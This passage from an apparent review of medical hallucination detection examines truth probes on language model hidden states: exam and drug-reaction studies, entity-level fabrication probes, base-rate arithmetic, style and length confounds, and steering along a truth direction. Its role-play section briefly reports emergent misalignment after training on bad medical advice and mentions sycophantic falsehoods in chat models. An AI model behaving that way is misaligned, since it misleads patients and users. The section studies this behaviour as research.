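|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 0.514 | 0.519 | −0.037 to +0.048 |
| 8 billion | 0.700 | 0.734 | +0.002 to +0.065 |
| 32 billion | 0.737 | 0.838 | +0.071 to +0.130 |

The inserted vectors clearly helped the largest model, but they alter its computation, much as a well-chosen instruction would, whereas a linear probe only reads hidden states that the model computes anyway. The higher score is therefore better evidence of how well developers can adapt a model to check answers than of what its usual hidden states contain.

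Both kinds of probe needed medical examples in their training data. When Mrykhin and Malykh trained them on another model's trivia and maths answers and tested them on that model's MedQA answers, the linear probe scored 0.51 and the version with inserted vectors 0.53. The prompt in these tests also allowed only a letter as the answer, with no explanation, so the tests did not measure whether the probes could find a false sentence within a longer piece of reasoning.

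*Readable but Not Controllable* (Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues, 2026), a larger medical study, seems more encouraging at first. It collected about 21,000 answers from each of four models. Three had extra medical training (BioMistral, Meditron and PMC-LLaMA) and one did not (Llama-3.1-8B). The questions came from MedQA, MedMCQA and two sets of PubMedQA questions about biomedical research. A linear probe read the activity of units in one layer as the model was about to answer. Its AUROC for all the questions combined was between 0.77 and 0.86.

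Mixing datasets inflates these scores. Meditron was wrong on 74% of MedQA questions but only 5% of the larger PubMedQA set, so a probe could score well by recognising MedQA's exam questions and predicting errors on them. The published counts of right and wrong answers are enough to calculate the score of a rule that uses only the dataset each question came from.

| AUROC | BioMistral | Meditron | PMC-LLaMA | Llama-3.1-8B |
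|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, all datasets together | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Rule that knows only the dataset | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Probe, MedQA only | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.79 |
| Probe, MedMCQA only | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.86 |

For Meditron and PMC-LLaMA, the probe barely beats this rule and is weak within either exam. One likely reason is that these two models were mostly guessing. Their error rates on the exams were 71% to 75%, close to the 75% expected from choosing randomly among four options. When a model guesses, it lacks the relevant knowledge whether or not the answer is correct, so its hidden states contain little that could separate right answers from wrong ones. The smallest Qwen3 model may also have been mostly guessing.

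The results for Llama-3.1-8B are better evidence of a real signal. The model was wrong on 29% of MedQA questions and 22% of MedMCQA questions, and its probe had AUROCs of 0.79 on MedQA and 0.86 on MedMCQA. A probe trained on its MedQA answers had an AUROC of 0.82 on MedMCQA, and one trained on its MedMCQA answers had an AUROC of 0.76 on MedQA. Probes trained on PubMedQA did much worse on the two exams, with AUROCs of 0.54 to 0.59.

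Vankadaru and colleagues also compared the probe with simpler methods on the mixed data. For Llama-3.1-8B, the probability of the answer's tokens gave an AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.86 for the probe. For BioMistral, the scores were 0.74 and 0.81. For PMC-LLaMA, token probability scored 0.27, well below 0.5, which means that answers with higher probability were more often wrong. Reversing the ranking would give 0.73, close to the probe's 0.77. The mixture of datasets could also produce this reversal, if the model gave higher probabilities to its exam answers than to its answers about research.

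The signal was spread across many units. In BioMistral, a probe using 500 randomly chosen units scored 0.807, compared with 0.769 for one using all 14,336 units in the layer. A probe with more inputs can more easily fit chance patterns in its training data. The researchers also tried to correct answers by changing the most informative units, but failed.

### Adverse drug reactions

*Probing Large Language Model Hidden States for Adverse Drug Reaction Knowledge* (Berkowitz, Weissenbacher and colleagues, 2025) covers a narrower subject than exam questions, which test many kinds of medical knowledge. The study used 399 pairs of a drug and a reaction from a published reference set. There is established evidence that the drug causes the reaction in 165 of the pairs, and no such evidence in the other 234.

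The researchers gave the model Gemma-2-9b only the name of each drug. They passed the model's hidden states through a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites each hidden state as a long list of features, most of them zero. For each of four reactions, a logistic regression classifier used these features to predict whether the drug causes that reaction. For comparison, they asked the model directly whether the drug was known to cause the reaction and recorded the probability of "yes" or "no".

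| Reaction | Classifier (AUROC) | Significantly better than asking? |
|---|---|---|
| Acute kidney injury | 0.957 | Yes |
| Acute liver injury | 0.902 | No |
| Acute myocardial infarction | 0.954 | Yes |
| Gastrointestinal bleeding | 0.963 | Yes |

These scores are among the highest in medicine, but they do not show that the model contains knowledge of side effects that is missing from its answers. Each classifier was trained on labelled drugs and could score well just by matching new drugs to similar ones. For example, several common painkillers belong to one family and can cause stomach bleeding. A classifier that recognised the family from a few labelled members could predict the risk for the rest, even if the model had never linked any of them to bleeding. Holding out whole drug families from the training data would test this explanation.

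The features were hard to interpret. The researchers found some connection with science in only 46.6% of those the classifiers used. One feature in the kidney classifier concerned footwear or ankles. Berkowitz and colleagues suggest a link through conditions that affect mobility or circulation, but with about 100 drugs per reaction and 131,072 features to choose from, a coincidence is at least as plausible. They also acknowledge that they did little to improve the wording of the direct question.

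The study measures whether hidden states help to classify drugs, but it doesn't test whether a probe would detect when the model writes something false about a drug's side effects.

### Fabricated details in long answers

A model usually answers a patient's question in several paragraphs that mix correct and false details. A single score for the whole reply would not tell a clinician which detail to check, so Obeso and colleagues separately scored each entity, meaning a specific detail such as a name, number, date or citation.

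To get labels, the researchers asked models for long factual answers with as many specific details as possible. Claude Sonnet 4 then picked out the entities, searched the web for each one and marked it "supported", "not supported" or "insufficient information". The researchers counted the last two as fabricated. They discarded any entity that did not match the original text word for word, in case Claude had invented it while checking.

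The researchers measured the quality of these labels in two ways. A person independently checked 50 entities and agreed with Claude on 84% of them. They also reworded passages from Wikipedia and inserted 904 errors. Claude caught 729, or 80.6%, but wrongly marked 15.8% of the unchanged entities as fabricated.

That second error rate could make most of the "fabricated" labels wrong. If 100 of 1,000 entities were false, Claude would mark about 81 of them and 142 of the genuine ones as fabricated at the measured rates. Obscure but genuine details are probably the hardest to confirm by web search, so a probe trained on such labels may partly detect obscurity. However, Wikipedia passages differ from models' own answers, so the error rate on those answers could be higher or lower.

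The probe uses logistic regression to estimate the probability that each token belongs to a fabricated entity. An entity's score is the highest probability among its tokens. Averaging would dilute the signal because only part of an entity may be false, such as the last digits in "born in 2002".

At first, the training loss compares every token with its label, which gives the probe plenty of examples. Most tokens lie outside any entity, so this loss gives those inside ten times as much weight. The researchers then gradually replace it with a loss that uses only the highest-scoring token in each entity. This trains the probe to give a high score to at least one token in a fabricated entity and low scores to all tokens in a genuine one.

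For the medical test, the researchers used English, single-message prompts from HealthBench. They left out refusals and tested 1,500 replies from each of two Llama models. None of these replies appeared in the training data, although some training prompts concerned other medical topics. The table also includes a stronger kind of probe that adds small trainable parts, called LoRA adapters, to the model's layers.

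| Method | 8B model: AUROC | 8B model: recall | 70B model: AUROC | 70B model: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token perplexity | 0.651 | 20% | 0.645 | 24% |
| Token entropy | 0.665 | 25% | 0.647 | 24% |
| Semantic entropy | 0.654 | 24% | 0.604 | 26% |
| Linear probe | 0.856 | 58% | 0.873 | 65% |
| Probe with LoRA adapters | 0.896 | 68% | 0.906 | 71% |

Recall here is the share of fabricated entities that each method catches when it wrongly flags 10% of genuine ones. The linear probe catches about two and a half times as many as semantic entropy in both models. The adapters raise recall further but can change what the model writes. Without safeguards, they lowered the 8B model's accuracy on a general knowledge exam from 70.9% to 63.4%. Adding a penalty for departing from the original model's output brought accuracy back to 71.2% and reduced detection almost not at all.

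Part of the gap arises because semantic entropy is poorly suited to long text. To score an entity, the researchers cut the reply off just before it, had the model continue ten times and measured how much the continuations differed in meaning. After "Side effects include", the continuations could name ten different genuine side effects, and the method would still report high uncertainty. The alternatives to the probe did much better on trivia questions, which have one short answer. Token entropy scored 0.938 for the 8B model, higher than the linear probe's 0.918. For the 70B model, the probe scored higher, at 0.948 compared with 0.842. This trivia test was unusually clean because the researchers kept only questions that the model had answered correctly in all five attempts or wrongly in all five.

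Asking the model to check itself was also less reliable on longer text. The researchers showed each model a sentence from its own reply and asked whether it contained a hallucination. The AUROC was 0.81 to 0.89 on trivia but 0.58 to 0.68 on long answers. Extra training for this task helped only slightly. P(True) may therefore be a strong baseline on exam questions but a weak one on a chatbot's ordinary replies.

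Linear probes trained only on short trivia answers scored about 0.10 lower on long answers than probes trained on long answers did, and adding more trivia did not close the gap. Probes trained on long answers lost less than 0.05 when tested on short ones. The need for long training answers is inconvenient because short ones are much cheaper to label.

Developers can use long labelled answers from one model to train a probe on another. A probe on Mistral-Small-24B did about as well when trained on Llama-3.1-8B's text as when trained on Mistral's own. Probes on larger models were generally best at checking other models' text, whichever model wrote it. Mrykhin and Malykh found the same advantage for larger models on trivia answers.

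The probe also had some success outside its training task. On maths problems, its AUROC was 0.864 for the 70B model, even though the solutions contained no labelled entities. It read tokens throughout each solution, which may explain why it did better than a probe that reads only the question. But the researchers scored each solution by its highest token score, and longer solutions have more chances to include a high one. If wrong solutions tended to be longer, length alone could raise the AUROC.

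These results show that a probe can predict which entities in a medical reply are fabricated. Obeso and colleagues used the questions from HealthBench but not its scoring criteria, so the results do not show whether the probe also predicts the reply's rubric score.

One of the researchers' examples shows what an entity check can miss. They asked Llama-3.3-70B to plan treatment for a woman with bipolar disorder who had become manic three days after giving birth. The model recommended 600–900 mg of lithium a day, which the researchers describe as too little for acute mania, and called lithium generally compatible with breastfeeding, which overstates its safety. Claude was instructed to check whether each entity was right in its context, so it could have marked the dose as wrong. But the claim about breastfeeding contains no false name, number or date. The error is in how it relates lithium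 to breastfeeding, and the probe is not directly trained to detect such errors.

### How many alarms are right

A clinician who sees a warning needs to know how likely it is to be right, which depends on the detector's recall and false-alarm rate and on how common errors are. If 100 of 1,000 entities were false, the linear probe, at 65% recall and a 10% false-alarm rate, would flag 65 of the false entities and 90 of the 900 genuine ones. Of its 155 flags, 65 (42%) would be right, and it would miss 35 false entities.

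The general formula for the share of flags that are right, known as precision, is:

precision = πR / [πR + (1 − π)F]

Here π is the share of entities that are false, R is the recall and F is the false-alarm rate. The same probe would be right in 74% of its flags if 30% of the entities were false, but in only 12% if 2% were. With 10% false, as in the original case, semantic entropy would be right in 26 of 116 flags, or 22%. All these figures assume that Claude's labels are correct.

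The medical exam results also show that warnings about a more accurate model can be less reliable simply because it makes fewer mistakes. Vankadaru and colleagues set each probe's threshold to catch 70% of wrong answers. About 75% of the answers flagged for Meditron were wrong, compared with only 51% for Llama-3.1-8B, although Llama's probe had the higher AUROC. Meditron made more errors, so flagging its answers at random would have been right 56% of the time, compared with 21% for Llama. Llama's probe therefore improved far more on chance.

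A long reply also gives the probe more chances to raise a false alarm. Suppose a reply contains 20 genuine entities and the probe has a 10% chance of wrongly flagging each one. If these errors were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. That might be acceptable in a system that marks individual details for checking, but a system that blocked every reply with a flag would block most fully correct replies of this length.

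### Letting the model decline to answer

Selective answering uses the probe to decide whether the model should reply. Obeso and colleagues tested it on SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions mostly unrelated to medicine. They used the version of the probe with adapters and a penalty for changing the model's output. If any token scored above 0.5, the system stopped and replied that it did not know. The table converts their percentages for Llama-3.3-70B into results per 1,000 questions.

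| Per 1,000 questions | Without the probe | With the probe |
|---|---|---|
| Attempted | 761 | 191 |
| Right | 212 | 96 |
| Wrong | 549 | 95 |

The probe removed 83% of the wrong answers, but it also removed 55% of the right ones. Half of the remaining answers were wrong. Obeso and colleagues consider the loss of right answers too high for practical use.

The outcome was worse for Qwen-2.5-7B, which answered only 5.5% of its attempted questions correctly without the probe and 11.3% with it. Accuracy stayed low because declining some questions doesn't give a model the knowledge to answer the rest.

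The right threshold in medicine would depend on what happens after the model declines to answer. If a pharmacist can answer within minutes, it may be acceptable to lose half of the correct answers in order to avoid most of the wrong ones. But losing a correct answer could harm a patient who has no one else to ask. Nobody can set the threshold from SimpleQA, because it doesn't separate harmless errors from dangerous ones.

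## Comparing models and separating representation from style

No published study appears to have measured both representation quality and the quality of open-ended medical answers across several models, or across several versions of one model, so the evidence on whether models with better representations give better medical answers is indirect. The closest result is on general knowledge, where *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that truth probes worked better on more capable models. Clearer representations may have helped make those models more capable, but greater size and more training could also have improved both the representations and the capabilities.

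The medical results are mixed. Probe AUROC rose with model size across the four models Mishra and colleagues studied. But in Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's tests on drug statements, the best probe scored about the same on all 16 models, while the models' own multiple-choice judgments varied widely. The small differences in representation quality are unlikely to explain this variation, although the multiple-choice format may account for part of it.

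Probe scores on models' own answers don't show which model represents truth better. In the study by Vankadaru and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B had both higher exam accuracy and a higher probe AUROC than Meditron and PMC-LLaMA, but each probe was tested on a different set of answers, the right and wrong ones its own model gave. A fair comparison of representation quality needs the same test for every model.

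### Why a raw correlation misleads

Larger models trained on more data usually have more medical knowledge, separate true statements from false ones more cleanly and write more polished prose. Developers then train these models further to follow instructions and write replies that people prefer. This post-training can add headings, caveats and detail that earn rubric points. Probe AUROC and rubric scores could therefore rise together across models even if hidden states had no effect on answer quality.

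Adjusting for size alone would not solve this. *MedPsy* (2026) reports that its 1.7-billion-parameter model beat MedGemma-27B, a medical model about 16 times as large, on HealthBench. Training can therefore matter more than size for a rubric score. Three graders ranked the five models compared in the same order, on both the standard and the hard questions. The graders were all language models, so they could agree on the order and still share a preference for one style of answer.

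Partial correlation is a standard way to adjust for a third variable. It estimates how strongly two quantities would correlate if the third did not vary:

r(xy·z) = (r(xy) − r(xz) r(yz)) / √[(1 − r(xz)²)(1 − r(yz)²)]

Here x is representation quality, y is the rubric score and z is the average length of a model's answers. Suppose that representation quality and rubric score have a correlation of 0.6, and that each has a correlation of 0.7 with length. The partial correlation is:

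(0.6 − 0.7 × 0.7) / √[(1 − 0.49)(1 − 0.49)] = 0.11 / 0.51 ≈ 0.22

Adjusting for answer length removes most of the apparent relationship, but that doesn't prove that style produced it. A model with clearer representations might include more correct facts, which would make its answers both longer and better. Adjusting for length would then remove some of the effect the researchers wanted to measure. The adjustment can also remove too little of style's effect, because length is only a rough measure of style.

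A small number of models makes any such estimate very uncertain. The usual confidence interval for a correlation starts by converting it to a scale on which the error is roughly normal:

z = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)], with a standard error of 1 / √(n − 3)

For a correlation of 0.6 over nine models, z is 0.693 with a standard error of 0.408, which gives a 95% interval for the correlation of about −0.11 to 0.90. The data would be compatible with no relationship or a very strong one. Adjusting for length would widen the interval to between −0.58 and 0.80.

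By the same calculation, excluding zero would take at least 11 models for a raw correlation of 0.6 and about 85 for a partial correlation of 0.22. These numbers are optimistic because the formula assumes independent observations. Models from one family share training data and methods, so ten versions of Llama provide less information than ten unrelated models.

### How style enters the probe score

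Testing every model on the same statements removes the most obvious effect of style, since none of the models wrote the statements. But the same sentence can be familiar to one model and unusual to another. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* found that probe AUROC falls as the model assigns lower probability to the text. A model trained on many textbooks might therefore score higher on statements worded like a textbook than an equally knowledgeable model trained on patients' messages, and rewording the test might reverse the order.

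A probe's measured accuracy can also depend on the format around a statement. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, trained probes on plain statements and tested them on statements formatted as user chat messages. For Llama-3.3-70B, the AUROC was 0.92 at layer 56 but no better than chance at layers 24 to 30. A researcher who chose one of those earlier layers could wrongly conclude that the model did not represent truth in conversation. Poulis and colleagues also found that layer, instructions and task difficulty affect the truth direction, so a setup that suits one model may understate how well another represents truth.

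Model size also biases the comparison. Larger models generally have more layers, and taking the best of many layers inflates the score more than taking the best of a few. They also tend to have longer hidden states, so a probe has more weights and can more easily fit accidental patterns in the training statements. The larger model could look better or worse than it should, depending on how the researchers choose the layer and fit the probe.

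### A clinical signal made mostly of words

*The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (Tayebi Arasteh, 2026) is the largest medical comparison of hidden states across models, covering 22 open models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. It examines the strength of the evidence for a claim, which is different from whether the claim is true. A treatment can work even though the only evidence so far is one small trial, and large trials sometimes overturn well-established practices.

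Tayebi Arasteh gave 20,611 clinical claims one of four evidence grades, from high to very low. A linear probe predicted the grade from each model's hidden state at the end of the claim. For comparison, a word-only classifier predicted it without a language model, using the claim's words and short sequences of letters and giving more weight to those found in fewer claims. The AUROCs below are averages over four comparisons, each grade against the other three.

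| Classifier and test | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Words only | 0.789 |
| Hidden states, median of 22 models | 0.718 |
| Hidden states, claims from a single source | 0.599 |
| Hidden states, topics absent from training | 0.580 |
| Hidden states, grading system absent from training | 0.520 |

A baseline that used only the claim's words predicted the evidence grade better than the probe on hidden states did, and the probe fell to about chance on an unfamiliar grading system. The probe did beat a classifier that used the claim's length, hedging and word frequency, by 0.113. Every model's probe also clearly beat one trained on shuffled labels, so without the word-only baseline, a researcher might have concluded that all 22 models represent the strength of evidence.

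To test whether the probe captured information beyond wording, Tayebi Arasteh computed the partial correlation between the probe's score and the true grade, adjusting for the word-only classifier's score. The adjustment reduced the correlation from 0.372 to 0.114. The paper reports that the remaining correlation was not significant in any of the 22 models, which is surprising because a correlation above about 0.04 would normally be significant with 3,093 test claims. It is safer to conclude that any information beyond the words was slight.

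The signal did not get clearer in larger models. Across six sizes of Qwen3, AUROC fell from 0.757 at 0.6 billion parameters to 0.704 at 14 billion, then recovered to 0.725 at 32 billion. Extra medical training had no reliable effect, and models trained for step-by-step reasoning scored 0.022 lower than the others. Tayebi Arasteh argues that a real competence should improve with size or specialist training.

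The fitting method may explain some of the decline. Adding hidden states to the word-only score lowered AUROC by an average of 0.056. More information should not make a well-fitted classifier worse, so the combined classifier was probably fitting accidental patterns in its 14,425 training claims. The drop was only 0.020 for the smallest model, which is consistent with longer hidden states making this overfitting worse. The study is therefore good evidence that wording can produce a convincing signal, but weaker evidence that larger models represent evidence strength less clearly.

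Tayebi Arasteh also asked the models to state the grade. Their median accuracy was 22%, slightly below the 25% expected by chance, while the probe reached 47%. The paper concludes that the models carry a signal that is missing from their answers. However, about 96% of the graded claims came from a database of trial reports, and the study graded them by how each trial's risk of bias ranked within that database. The cutoffs cannot be worked out from an instruction to rate the evidence, but the probe learned them from thousands of labelled examples, so its training explains part of the gap.

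These findings show that a probe can have an AUROC of about 0.7 or higher in every model and still do worse than a classifier that uses only the words. Truth probes on medical exam answers often score in the same range, so they need the same comparison. The findings do not show that truth probes also rely on wording. On claims selected to make grade and truth independent, the grade direction predicted truth with an AUROC of 0.504, about chance.

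### When the labels depend on length

Style can also distort a comparison through the labels. To mark large numbers of answers automatically, researchers often measure how many words an answer shares with a short reference. One such measure, ROUGE-L, finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts. It then combines the share of the answer that matches (precision) with the share of the reference that matches (recall):

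F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the reference answer is "twice daily" and a model writes "Adults should take this medicine twice daily with food unless a doctor advises otherwise". Two of its 14 words match, so precision is 1/7, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.25. Many studies count an answer as wrong if its F1 is below 0.3, so they would mislabel this correct answer because it is long.

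Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, analysed how such mistakes affect tests of error detectors. If the labelling errors are unrelated to the detector's scores, they pull the AUROC towards 0.5 but favour no particular detector. If the errors and the scores both depend on length, the AUROC can be systematically too high or too low.

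An invented example shows how large the distortion can be. A model gives 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones, and half of each group are long. A detector that flags every long answer as wrong has a true AUROC of 0.5, because length is unrelated to correctness. If all 50 long right answers are mislabelled as wrong, the 50 answers still labelled right are all short, while 100 of the 150 labelled wrong are long. The detector's measured AUROC then rises to 0.83.

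*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found large distortions when it tested detectors on general-knowledge questions. On one set of Mistral-7B's answers, perplexity had an AUROC of 0.852 with ROUGE labels but only 0.584 when a language model judged correctness. Another detector, Eigenscore, measures how much a model's hidden states vary across repeated answers. Its scores correlated with answer length at 0.83 and 0.89 in the two models tested. A method that uses hidden states can therefore still measure mostly answer length.

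The two studies seem to disagree about whether answer length can be used to detect errors. *The Illusion of Progress* concludes that length rivals sophisticated detectors, even when a language model provides the labels. Averaging the length of repeated answers gave AUROCs of 0.721 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.713 for Mistral-7B, compared with 0.773 and 0.732 for semantic entropy. Santilli and colleagues found that length was the worst of the detectors when they used language models as judges.

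Much of the disagreement comes from how the studies measured length. Santilli and colleagues used the length of one answer. In *The Illusion of Progress*, that measure also came last of eight methods for Llama, at 0.671, though it did better for Mistral. The stronger length measures used several answers to each question. One measured how much the lengths varied, which partly reflects whether the answers agreed. This makes it closer to repeated sampling than to a test of whether long answers are wrong.

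Linear probes are vulnerable to the same problem because they are both trained and tested on labels. If the labels mark long answers as wrong, a probe can learn to detect length and still score well, because the test labels have the same fault. Santilli and colleagues found that the relative performance of probes changed sharply with the labelling method. They recommend language models as judges because their labels best matched those of human annotators on 450 answers. But they warn that judges and detectors could also share a bias towards certain vocabulary or writing styles, which would be harder to notice than a length bias. Neither study used medical questions.

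### Training that changes what a model says

Sturgeon and colleagues studied the opposite problem, in which answers change while representations stay almost the same. They had Llama-3.3-70B play 10 historical figures, including Charles Darwin, and five typical people of past eras. For each character, they wrote false claims that the character would have believed, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves", and false claims on the same topics that the character would have rejected.

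The researchers trained truth probes on simple factual statements and rescaled the scores so that the average false statement scored 0 and the average true one scored 1. If training had changed what the model represented as true, the scores for the character's false beliefs should have moved towards 1. They also presented each false belief as something the model had said, challenged it with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree", and recorded whether the model defended the claim. In a separate test, they asked a question whose answer depended on the claim.

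The table compares three kinds of training. The first used 300 question-and-answer examples written in character. The second used Open Character Training, which trains a model in several stages to match a written description of a character's voice and worldview. The third used bad medical advice and produced emergent misalignment, in which training on harmful examples from one narrow area makes a model behave badly on unrelated topics.

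| Training of Llama-3.3-70B | Shift of false claims towards "true" | Claims defended | Claims used in later reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-character examples | +0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | +0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Bad medical advice | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

After training on in-character examples, 98% of the model's answers fitted its character's identity, but its hidden states still placed the character's false beliefs closer to "false" than to "true". An answer about DNA in Darwin's voice would score very low on a rubric, even though the model's representation of the facts had barely changed. Two versions of one model can therefore represent truth about equally well but give answers of very different quality.

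The relationship between hidden states and behaviour also depended on the kind of training. The models in the second and third rows defended similar shares of their false claims, but hidden states shifted more than twice as much after training on bad medical advice. The two rows aren't fully comparable, because the +0.28 shift is for claims that denied or endorsed historical atrocities, while the behavioural figures cover a wider set of statements. Neutral claims barely shifted, so the study gives no reason to think that bad medical advice had a similar effect on the model's representation of ordinary medical facts.

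Hidden states still weakly predicted which claims a model would defend. Among the models trained on in-character examples, the share of claims defended rose from about 7% at one standard deviation below the average probe score to 27% at one standard deviation above it. The correlation between probe score and whether a model defended a claim was 0.21.

The study also shows that versions of a model can be difficult to compare. After a model was trained on bad medical advice, the cosine between its old and new truth directions was only about 0.58, so Sturgeon and colleagues trained a new probe for each trained model. Ying and colleagues found that post-training moved the representation of sycophantic falsehoods further from that of other falsehoods. A probe trained on plain facts might therefore miss more sycophantic errors in a chat model than in its base model.

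Rescaling sets the average scores for false and true statements to 0 and 1 in every model, which makes scores easier to compare but hides how far apart the averages originally were. If training halved the distance between the two groups while their spread stayed the same, the model would separate true from false statements less clearly, but the rescaled averages would still be 0 and 1. Researchers comparing representation quality must therefore also report the AUROC of each model's probe on the same held-out statements.

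### A design that separates representation from style

A study of the between-model question would need to control the probe's test, the answers and the choice of models. The table lists five controls and what each leaves unresolved.

| Control | What it holds constant or tests | What it leaves uncontrolled |
|---|---|---|
| Same statements for every model | Content and wording of the probe's test | How familiar each model is with that wording |
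| Answers rewritten in a common style, with claims unchanged | Length, format and tone | Number and choice of claims; errors made in rewriting |
| Word-only baselines | Whether vocabulary alone predicts the label | Cues in word order and structure |
| Comparison within each question | Difficulty and subject of the question | Differences in the models' size, training and style |
| Several checkpoints of one model | Architecture, size and much of the training data | Training that improves knowledge and style together |

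Researchers would train a separate probe for each model on the same true and false medical statements, then test it on facts absent from the probe's training data. Each statement should appear in several registers, because a single wording could favour the models that handle it best. They should choose layers using validation data. They could also reduce every hidden state to the same number of entries before fitting the probe, so that probes for larger models don't have more weights. That reduction might discard useful information from some models, so results with and without it would be worth reporting.

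A second language model could rewrite every medical answer to a common length and format. Physicians who don't know which model wrote the original could check that its claims had not changed, and graders would score both versions. A lead that disappeared after rewriting probably came from style, while one that remained probably reflected better content. But a fixed length can force the rewriter to cut claims from a long answer or pad a short one, and a capable rewriter may correct a wrong dose. Rewriting also removes clear organisation and a suitable tone, which help make an answer useful to a patient.

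Garcia-Fernandez, Felipe and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy AI for Medicine*, did the reverse, keeping the style and changing the claims. GPT-4o answered HealthBench questions, then rewrote each answer to make it medically false, with instructions to preserve its structure and style. Their detection system, CHECK, used the probabilities that three Llama models gave to the tokens in each answer, not the models' hidden states. It distinguished the original answers from the false versions with 98.4% accuracy.

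Pairs like these would be a useful test for a truth probe, since format and tone should not reveal which version is false. However, GPT-4o wrote the two versions under different instructions, which may have left traces in the choice of words, and the paper's main text reports no word-only classifier that could detect them. The study also treated the original answers as factual, although GPT-4o makes mistakes. GPT-4o was 96.2% accurate when asked, with five wordings of the question, whether each answer contained a hallucination, so deliberate falsehoods may be unusually easy to spot.

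Researchers should train one word-only classifier on the same statements as the probe and another on the models' answers. If the classifier trained on the statements matches the probe, the probe's AUROC is not evidence that the hidden states contain more than vocabulary. If the classifier trained on the answers predicts rubric scores from words such as "consult" or "guideline", the scores may reflect phrasing. However, a good word-only score does not prove that the probe or the graders rely on those words, because some words also carry medical content. For instance, the name of a contraindicated drug is a legitimate reason to mark an answer as unsafe.

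Comparing models on the same questions helps control for difficulty and wording, which can lower both probe scores and answer quality. *Do Large Language Models have Shared Weaknesses in Medical Question Answering?* (2023) found that most of the models it tested were less accurate on longer medical questions. For Llama-3.1-70B, doubling the number of words was associated with about 28% lower odds of a correct answer, while GPT-4o and Claude Opus showed no significant relationship. If models answer different sets of questions, differences in question length alone could change their ranking.

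In *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025) collected 16 answers to each maths and science question from each of ten models. To correct for differences between questions, they subtracted the question's average from each answer's measurements before calculating correlations. They left out questions that a model always got right or always got wrong, because these contain no differences in correctness to explain.

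Suppose a model answers an easy medical question twice, with probe scores of 0.9 and 0.8 and rubric scores of 0.8 and 0.9. It then answers a hard one twice, with probe scores of 0.4 and 0.3 and rubric scores of 0.2 and 0.3. Across all four answers, the correlation between probe and rubric scores is about 0.93, entirely because answers to the easy question score higher on both measures than answers to the hard one. But for each question, the answer with the higher probe score got the lower rubric score, so the correlation is −1 after subtracting each question's average probe and rubric scores.

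Feng and colleagues also estimated each correlation within one model before checking whether it appeared in others, because the models had different writing habits. Researchers could adapt this approach to medicine by writing a true and a false version of the fact that each question's answer depends on, and measuring the gap between the two versions' probe scores in every model. They would then subtract each question's average and each model's average from both the gaps and the answer scores. A positive correlation between the adjusted gaps and scores would mean that a model tends to answer unusually well where its hidden states separate true from false unusually clearly.

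Subtracting each model's average would remove its habit of writing long answers to every question. It would also remove any general advantage in representation quality, so this test can't replace a comparison of whole models. But it would provide hundreds of observations from a few models, whereas a comparison of nine models has only nine.

Comparing checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different stages of training, avoids differences in size and architecture, and developers already have the necessary copies. *MedPsy*, for example, reports benchmark scores for successive training stages. The most informative set would include some stages that added medical knowledge and others that changed only how the model wrote. If representation quality matters, probe AUROC and the scores of the rewritten answers should both rise after the medical stages, while style changes should mainly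 affect the scores of the original answers.

Most training stages change more than one thing. Medical training examples, for instance, usually teach both facts and a style of answering. Neighbouring checkpoints are also too similar to count as independent observations. Even if representations became clearer and rewritten answers improved at the same checkpoint, the training could have caused the two improvements separately.

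## Changing the representation to see whether answers change

Training changes a model's knowledge, style and hidden states together. Researchers can isolate the effect of the hidden states by changing only those while the model runs, keeping its parameters and the question fixed, and checking whether the answer changes. This method, called steering, tests whether the model uses the truth signal when it writes, which a probe cannot do.

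A probe can predict errors from a signal that doesn't cause them. For example, a hidden state may contain some information about a question's difficulty, which a probe can use even if no later layer does. If the model does use the signal, changing it should change what the model writes.

The usual intervention adds a vector to the hidden state at one layer:

h′ = h + αv

Here v is the truth direction, scaled to length 1, and α sets how far the hidden state h moves along it. A positive α moves h towards "true" and a negative α moves it towards "false". The later layers then use h′ instead of h.

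Any large push to a model's internal representation can change its answers, so researchers repeat the experiment with pushes of the same size in random directions. Suppose that pushing along the truth direction changes 12% of answers and pushing along random directions changes 10%. Only the two-percentage-point difference is evidence that the truth direction matters.

### Making a model treat false statements as true

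The clearest positive result comes from simple statements. Marks and Tegmark gave Llama-2 models two labelled examples, then a statement such as "The Spanish word 'fruta' means 'goat'", and asked for the label TRUE or FALSE. They added the truth direction to the hidden states over the end of each false statement and subtracted it for true ones. They scaled the direction so that adding it would move the average false statement's representation to that of the average true one, as measured by the probe.

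To measure the effect, they took the probability of TRUE minus the probability of FALSE and averaged it over many statements. The normalised indirect effect for false statements is:

NIE = (D\*₋ − D₋) / (D₊ − D₋)

D₊ is the average difference for true statements, D₋ is the average for false ones, and D\*₋ is the average for false ones after the intervention. If D₊ is 0.6, D₋ is −0.4 and the intervention raises the average for false statements to 0.2, the effect is (0.2 + 0.4)/(0.6 + 0.4), or 0.6. A value of 0 means that the intervention changed nothing on average. A value of 1 means that, after the intervention, the model labelled false statements TRUE as confidently on average as it labelled true ones.

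| Source of the direction | 13B model: false to true | 13B model: true to false | 70B model: false to true | 70B model: true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities and negations, difference of means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Cities and negations, logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Likely and unlikely text, difference of means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

Shifting the models' representations along a direction learned from statements about cities changed how they labelled statements about Spanish vocabulary. In the smaller model, the direction found by difference of means had a much larger effect than the one found by logistic regression, although the two classified the vocabulary statements about equally well. A direction's accuracy as a classifier therefore does not guarantee that shifting representations along it will have a large effect on the model's answers.

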